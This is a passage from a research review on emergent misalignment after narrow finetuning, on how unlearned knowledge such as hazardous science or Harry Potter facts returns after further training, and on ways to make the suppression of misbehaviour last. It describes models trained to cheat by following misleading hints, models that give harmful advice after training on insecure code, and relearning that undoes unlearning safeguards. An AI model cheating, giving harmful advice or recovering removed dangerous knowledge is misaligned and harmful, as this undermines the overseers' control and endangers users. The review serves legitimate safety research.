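If finetuning adds a constant bias, the bias should show up even on text unrelated to the finetuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports such a shift and describes what it contains. The researchers ran each model on 10,000 pieces of web text before and after finetuning and averaged the difference between its states for the first five tokens. When they added a multiple of this average to the finetuned model's states, the model wrote text resembling its finetuning data.

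An AI agent with access to these traces identified at least the broad subject or behaviour behind the finetuning in 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent without the traces did so in only 39 per cent, even though it could question the models ten times as often. The models included some finetuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

The researchers suspect overfitting. When every finetuning example is about the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. This is a simpler explanation for the breadth than a malicious character. In a model trained on risky financial advice, for example, the trace pointed to words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a finetuned Llama model told a bored user to invest in cryptocurrency. Some misalignment that looks general may therefore be bad advice about the original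 subject, given in answer to unrelated questions, although this can't explain answers about ruling the world or killing people.

Mixing pretraining text into the finetuning data greatly reduced the trace, even at one pretraining example for every ten finetuning examples. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. However, the researchers tested this on models that had learned false facts, not on misaligned ones. Removing the trace may not remove the behaviour either, since Dubiński and colleagues found that mixed data could leave misalignment that appeared only with certain prompts.

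### Characters that become less distinct

Finetuning might also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 characters. They compared each original model with copies trained on secure and insecure code.

The copies trained on insecure code gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, and to 48 per cent after training on secure code. On a personality questionnaire, the share rose from 30 to 60 per cent with insecure code but fell slightly with secure code. The model made no mistakes when asked to look up numbers in a table, so it could still follow instructions.

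Answers also became less consistent when a model played the same character repeatedly. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code and by 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of the loss came from finetuning in general.

To look for a cause inside Qwen3-235B, they recorded its states for 1,000 characters and calculated how many directions the differences between them effectively used:

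(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.6. At the last layer, the value was 10.5 per cent lower in the insecure copy than in the original model, and the drop in the secure copy was less than half as large. Averaged over all layers, however, the insecure and secure copies differed by only half a percentage point. The last layer feeds directly into the output, so the model may still distinguish the characters well but express them more crudely.

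The questionnaires suggest that the misaligned models were not simply playing a villain. The original models rated care and fairness low when they played toxic characters, whereas most of the insecure copies rated these values highly when they were not playing a character. A model playing a villain might lie on a questionnaire, but the high ratings also fit a model that agrees too strongly with everything.

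### Which accounts can hold together

Most of these accounts explain different steps, so they could be true together. A model may already represent reckless or malicious speakers, and strengthening that representation may be the most efficient way to fit bad advice. Training could store part of the change in the prefix, where it affects every question. Some of the change would then appear as a constant trace on unrelated text, similar to the common shift that hides old facts. Costa and Vicente also expect that a model could move toward a darker character and, at the same time, get worse at telling characters apart.

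A constant bias alone seems harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that misalignment weakens as questions become less like the finetuning data. But finetuning could add both a constant bias towards harmful answers and a second bias that depends on the question. Suppose a good answer scores 4 points higher than a harmful one before finetuning. If the constant bias adds 2 points to the harmful answer and the second bias adds 3 more only for medical questions, the harmful answer gains 5 points on medical questions, enough to overtake the good one, but only 2 on history questions. Zhao and colleagues could test this by restoring the prefix and checking whether misalignment still weakens with distance from the finetuning data.

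Li and colleagues argue that this weakening rules out a general evil persona, because models they instructed to be evil showed almost no such trend on average. But individual models differed widely. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.66 with an evil prompt and −0.65 after finetuning on insecure code. In Gemma 3 27B, it was +0.69 with the prompt and −0.84 after finetuning. These results are evidence against a complete and uniform change of character, but not against one that is stronger in some contexts than in others.

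Vetter and colleagues steered persona features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Zhao and colleagues replaced the prefix entries in the same models, but neither group did both. Researchers could finetune one of these models on bad advice, restore the original prefix entries, and measure how active the harmful persona features are while the model answers unrelated questions. If the prefix spreads misalignment by activating those features, their activity should fall as the answers improve. If the answers improve while the features stay active, the prefix must carry much of the bias in some other way.

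## Unlearned knowledge, and what makes removal last

If revival depends on features that survive inside a model, it should fail once those features are gone. Unlearning can test this because it is meant to remove particular knowledge from the weights as well as from the answers. Most unlearning methods are a form of finetuning. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual gradient step to raise the loss on the unwanted text. It is often combined with ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's other abilities.

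Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for success. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead, complete removal would leave it with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

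where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning method and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used held-out facts instead. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of 157 multiple-choice questions, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so the retraining could not teach the answers in the fifth group.

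For knowledge from pretraining, models unlearned with each of the three methods tested recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. With one method, recovery stayed high even when the unlearning was so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, about the level of guessing.

Most of the knowledge survived unlearning, but the 88 per cent figure somewhat overstates how much because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 per cent on questions with four options, the unlearned one would recover to about 53 per cent. Guessing alone would score 25 per cent, so the unlearned model would have regained about 79 per cent of the original's lead over guessing.

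Invented birthdays, which the model had learned through finetuning, were easier to remove. After two of the three methods, the model recovered less than 35 per cent of its accuracy on them. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so little of the original knowledge may have remained. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, tests that use facts added by finetuning will make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

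They also checked that their test can detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model birthdays by training only its lower layers, then froze those layers and trained the upper ones to suppress some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 per cent, although the layers that stored them had not changed. Retraining on some of these birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent. The test could still miss facts that are hidden separately, each in a different place in the model.

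### Relearning from harmless text

Deeb and Roger retrained their models on part of the unlearned material. In benign relearning, unlearned knowledge returns after finetuning on harmless data that does not contain it. Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that even finetuning on data unrelated to that knowledge can restore it.

A higher score after such finetuning does not prove that anything was revived, because the new data might teach the answers or help the model to infer them. The proper control is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted material and then given the same finetuning:

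revival = rise in the unlearned model's score − rise in the retrained model's score

Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive, so many studies omit this control.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) created BLUR, a benchmark that tests whether recovery depends on how relevant the finetuning text is to the unlearned material. They made models unlearn the Harry Potter books, hazardous science or facts about 200 famous people, then finetuned them on text of high, medium or low relevance. For Harry Potter, the three texts were a description of Harry, a general text about wizards and magic, and Lorem Ipsum filler text. The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the new answer. The table shows the average score over three unlearning methods.

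| Unlearned subject | Before finetuning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Low relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous science | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Famous people | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Recovery rose with relevance, although for famous people the filler made the scores slightly worse. But the scores also depend on how fluently the model writes. After gradient ascent on hazardous science, the model's answers had a perplexity of 229, compared with 1.5 for the original model's, meaning that the original model assigned the new answers extremely low probability. Some unlearned models inserted strings of meaningless symbols into their answers. Learning to write normal sentences again would raise the overlap with the old answers even if no facts came back.

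The description of Harry also gave his date of birth, and one of the test questions asked for his birthday, so some of the apparent recovery was probably new learning. BLUR cannot show how much because it has no retrained model for comparison.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) also found that Hu and colleagues had trained for more gradient steps on the longer texts, because they compared the three kinds of text after one pass through each. Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of steps and used the best score each model reached along the way. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared, and on Harry Potter the filler worked about as well as the description of Harry.

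### The form of the sentence

Yoon and colleagues argue that shared sentence form matters more than shared subject. They tested this on a Llama-2 7B chat model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of these authors, then gave it details such as each one's date and place of birth and asked for the author's full name.

One harmless dataset asked other questions about the same authors, such as what genre they wrote in. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

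similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer sentence)

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first dataset and 0.45 for the second.

Training on the first dataset brought back none of the names, even though the dataset contained them. Training on the second brought back 80 per cent of them after 23 steps and 70 per cent after 47. A model retrained without the ten authors recovered no names after training on either dataset, so the names must have survived in the unlearned model's weights. The test covered only ten authors.

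This seems to be because unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. Yoon and colleagues gave the unlearned model the opening of the usual answer, stopping before the name appeared. The model supplied the correct name about 90 per cent of the time, with no change to its weights. Safety training has a similar weakness when it acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response.

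Unlearning had also damaged what the model knew about the authors it was supposed to remember, and its answers about them had an overlap of only 0.10 with the correct ones. Training on questions that ask for those authors' names would repair this damage, and it would also help restore the forgotten names if the same change to the weights had caused both problems. Gradients from questions of the same form support this explanation, because they pointed much more in the direction that would restore the forgotten names. In Stone and Jupp's linear networks, too, relearning one item helps another most when the same change caused both errors.

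To make unlearning last, Yoon and colleagues rewrote the questions in many forms before training the model to forget the answers. After 50 steps, training on the other authors' names no longer brought back any of the forgotten names. Supplying the opening of the answer did not bring them back either, which suggests that the unlearning had affected the names themselves. The model also retained its knowledge of the other authors better, with an overlap of 0.41.

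However, this was an easier test because the later training still used the old form of question, which the new unlearning data no longer used. Finetuning on varied questions about other authors would be a harder test. The model had also learned about these authors through finetuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned this way are easier to remove.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar effect for knowledge from pretraining. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, training it on questions in the same form about other fictional worlds, such as one asking for Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored its scores more than training it on text about Harry did. The text about Harry had little effect even though it wholly or partly answered five of the ten test questions. But another model scored each response on how well it answered the question, so practice at answering trivia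 might have raised the scores without reviving any memories. There was no retrained model to rule this out.

Sentence form also doesn't explain why the filler text, Lorem Ipsum, helped. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity to the Harry Potter material at 0.182 for the filler and 0.189 for the description of Harry. Lorem Ipsum does not share a sentence form with English trivia in any useful sense, so both figures probably reflect little more than the overlap between any two strings of letters. The filler may have helped by repairing the damaged model more generally.

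Methods that only teach a model to withhold answers were less durable. Yoon and colleagues trained some models to say that they did not know the names, or to prefer such replies. These models stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent, but nearly all the names returned within a few steps of training on other authors' names. We would expect this if the training had suppressed the names without erasing them.

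### Facts that a retrained model also recovers

The model retrained without the ten authors recovered nothing because their names were arbitrary. Other facts can be inferred, so even a model that never learned them may improve on them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studied this in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw".

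The models they used are much simpler than language models. They represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers. In one design, TransE, the score for a fact is

‖h + r − t‖

where h, r and t represent the first entity, the relation and the second entity. A low score means that the model considers the fact likely. If Curie's birthplace is missing but the graph still contains her nationality and early education, the model may rank Warsaw highly anyway.

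Fazel and colleagues deleted 10 per cent of the facts using existing unlearning methods, then continued training on other true facts. As a control, they gave the same training to a model retrained without the deleted facts. That model also produced some of the deleted facts, by inferring them from the rest of the graph. Without the control, we would mistake those inferences for revived memories.

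Inference did not account for all of the recovered recall. Each deleted fact scored 1 if the model ranked the correct answer first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and so on. With TransE on the FB15k-237 graph, further training raised the unlearned model's average score by 0.044 more than the retrained model's for one unlearning method and by 0.074 more for another. These extra gains are 76 and 129 per cent of the difference between the original and retrained models' scores before the further training. They come from the most damaging of 48 training schedules, so they are a worst case rather than a typical result.

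Fazel and colleagues traced the extra recovery to the entities that deleted and remaining facts share. To forget Curie's birthplace, an unlearning method moves the numbers that represent Curie and Warsaw, which also damages other facts about both. Later training repairs those facts by moving the numbers back, and the deleted fact returns with them. The retrained model has no such change to undo. The forgotten authors' names may have returned in much the same way.

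This explanation also suggests which changes should last. In a simplified linear model, the fraction of a change in the weights that survives later training is

σ / (λ + σ)

where λ measures how strongly movement in that direction affects the facts in the later training, and σ gets smaller as the training gets longer. If σ is 1, a change survives at 10 per cent of its size when λ is 9 and at 80 per cent when λ is 0.25. When λ is zero, all of it survives.

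Fazel and colleagues designed an unlearning method that favours changes likely to last. It reduced the extra recovery by 46 to 82 per cent compared with the better of the two existing methods, depending on the graph and the type of model. Some of the deleted knowledge still came back. The formula assumes that gradients stay fixed and that training minimises a squared error, but neither was true of the actual training.

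### Knowledge left out from the start

The surest way to avoid leaving intact features in a model is never to create them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some from the full data and some from filtered data. The stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

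The filtered models also resisted attempts to train the missing knowledge back in, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best post-pretraining methods O'Brien and colleagues tested. According to their review of earlier work, a few hundred steps of finetuning usually defeat such methods.

This is good evidence that fast revival depends on what a model already contains. All the models had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens, so they differed mainly in whether they had been trained on the removed documents. Some of the resistance may still come from missing background knowledge, because the stricter filter matched certain terms and so also removed harmless biology that might have made the dangerous material easier to learn.

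The filtered models could still understand and use the missing information when the prompt contained it, so filtering had removed stored facts but left the general skills needed to work with them. A disposition such as hostility would be much harder to filter out, because examples of it appear throughout ordinary writing.

The same reasoning suggests that distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing model's outputs, could make unlearning last. If the existing model no longer reveals what it unlearned, a new network with random starting weights would never acquire the hidden features, and should relearn the material about as slowly as a filtered model. Starting from the unlearned model's weights instead would copy the hidden features into the new network. The outputs would also have to be free of traces of the unwanted knowledge, including in the probabilities of tokens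 that the model does not choose.

### Suppression that survives reasoning training

Developers often discover bad behaviour only after training and cannot start again. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared ways to suppress it. They first trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to wrong answers. They then suppressed the cheating in three ways:

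- **Supervised finetuning:** the model imitated correct reasoning and answers to questions that contained hints.
- **GRPO:** in this form of reinforcement learning, the model produced several answers to each question, and training strengthened the better ones.
- **PEARL:** this is He and colleagues' own version of GRPO, in which the model also had to continue from the openings of bad answers.

The researchers then trained the models on 6,000 examples of reasoning in mathematics and coding that had nothing to do with the hints. The table shows the cheating rate, which is how often a model switched to the wrong answer when a hint suggested it, counting only questions the model answered correctly without a hint.

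| Model | Method | Before reasoning training | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Supervised finetuning | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised finetuning | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | PEARL | 1.6% | 4.0% |

PEARL had the lowest cheating rate after reasoning training in both models, but mainly because it had started lower. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rate roughly doubled with every method. In Qwen3-4B, it rose more after PEARL than after supervised finetuning. GRPO had failed completely in Qwen3-4B, but the reasoning training then almost eliminated the cheating. The three Qwen models ended within about one percentage point of each other, which suggests that the reasoning data largely determined their final rates.

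The rise in hint-following after suppression in GPT-OSS-20B may be a partial return to the model's ordinary tendency to trust hints, rather than a revival of the trained cheating. The original model already followed misleading hints 26.1 per cent of the time before it was trained to cheat. Giving the original model the same reasoning training would help to distinguish between these explanations.

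He and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until it showed emergent misalignment. The misalignment did not come back after reasoning training. After supervised finetuning, for instance, the share of misaligned answers fell from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent, and after PEARL it stayed at about 0.1 per cent, or one answer in 800.

The methods differed much more when the researchers retrained the models on insecure code. They also gave the same training to the original model, which had never been misaligned.

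| Starting model | Misaligned answers before | After 18,000 examples of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed by supervised finetuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed by GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.7% |

If suppression had only hidden the misalignment, we would expect the misalignment to return faster than it first appeared in the original model. It returned more slowly with every method, the opposite of Ebbinghaus's saving. But the suppressed models had also received extra safety training, which may have masked any saving. A better control would be the original model given the same safety training without first being misaligned.

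PEARL's advantage was smaller for cheating. After 2,000 more examples of cheating, the rate in GPT-OSS-20B was 21.8 per cent with PEARL and about 36 per cent with each of the other two methods. In Qwen3-4B, supervised finetuning lasted better than PEARL after the same number of examples. He and colleagues suggest this is because supervised finetuning's training examples could target the hints directly.

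### Learning to recover from a bad start

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes how a response begins, and He and colleagues designed PEARL to correct this weakness. They collected bad answers from the misaligned model and cut them off at random points. The suppressed model then continued each answer, and training rewarded only the new text, according to how well it avoided the bad behaviour.

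In the earlier example of safety training, 80 per cent of compliant openings still led to a harmful answer, so later finetuning could undo the training just by making such openings likely again. If PEARL cut that figure to 5 per cent, the model would give harmful answers only 4.5 per cent of the time, even if 90 per cent of its openings were compliant.

PEARL's combination of bad openings and reinforcement learning seems to matter, because methods that used only one of them did less well. One method gave the model the same kind of unfinished answers but trained it to imitate a fixed change of course followed by a good answer. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, 12.5 per cent of that model's answers were misaligned. GRPO used reinforcement learning without the bad openings. When it and PEARL produced equal numbers of answers in training, the rates after the same insecure code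 were 1.5 per cent for GRPO and 0.1 per cent for PEARL. These tests do not show what the combination changes inside the model.

He and colleagues explain PEARL's durability by the range of bad starts it covers, but they did not compare the models' internal states. PEARL may weaken the features behind the misalignment, or it may leave them intact and add a gate that works throughout the answer. Their closest evidence on this question comes from the written reasoning of models trained to cheat. Before suppression, the reasoning led to the hinted answer in 33 per cent of the cases where the final answer was correct. Every suppression method reduced this to 7 per cent or less, including those less durable than PEARL.
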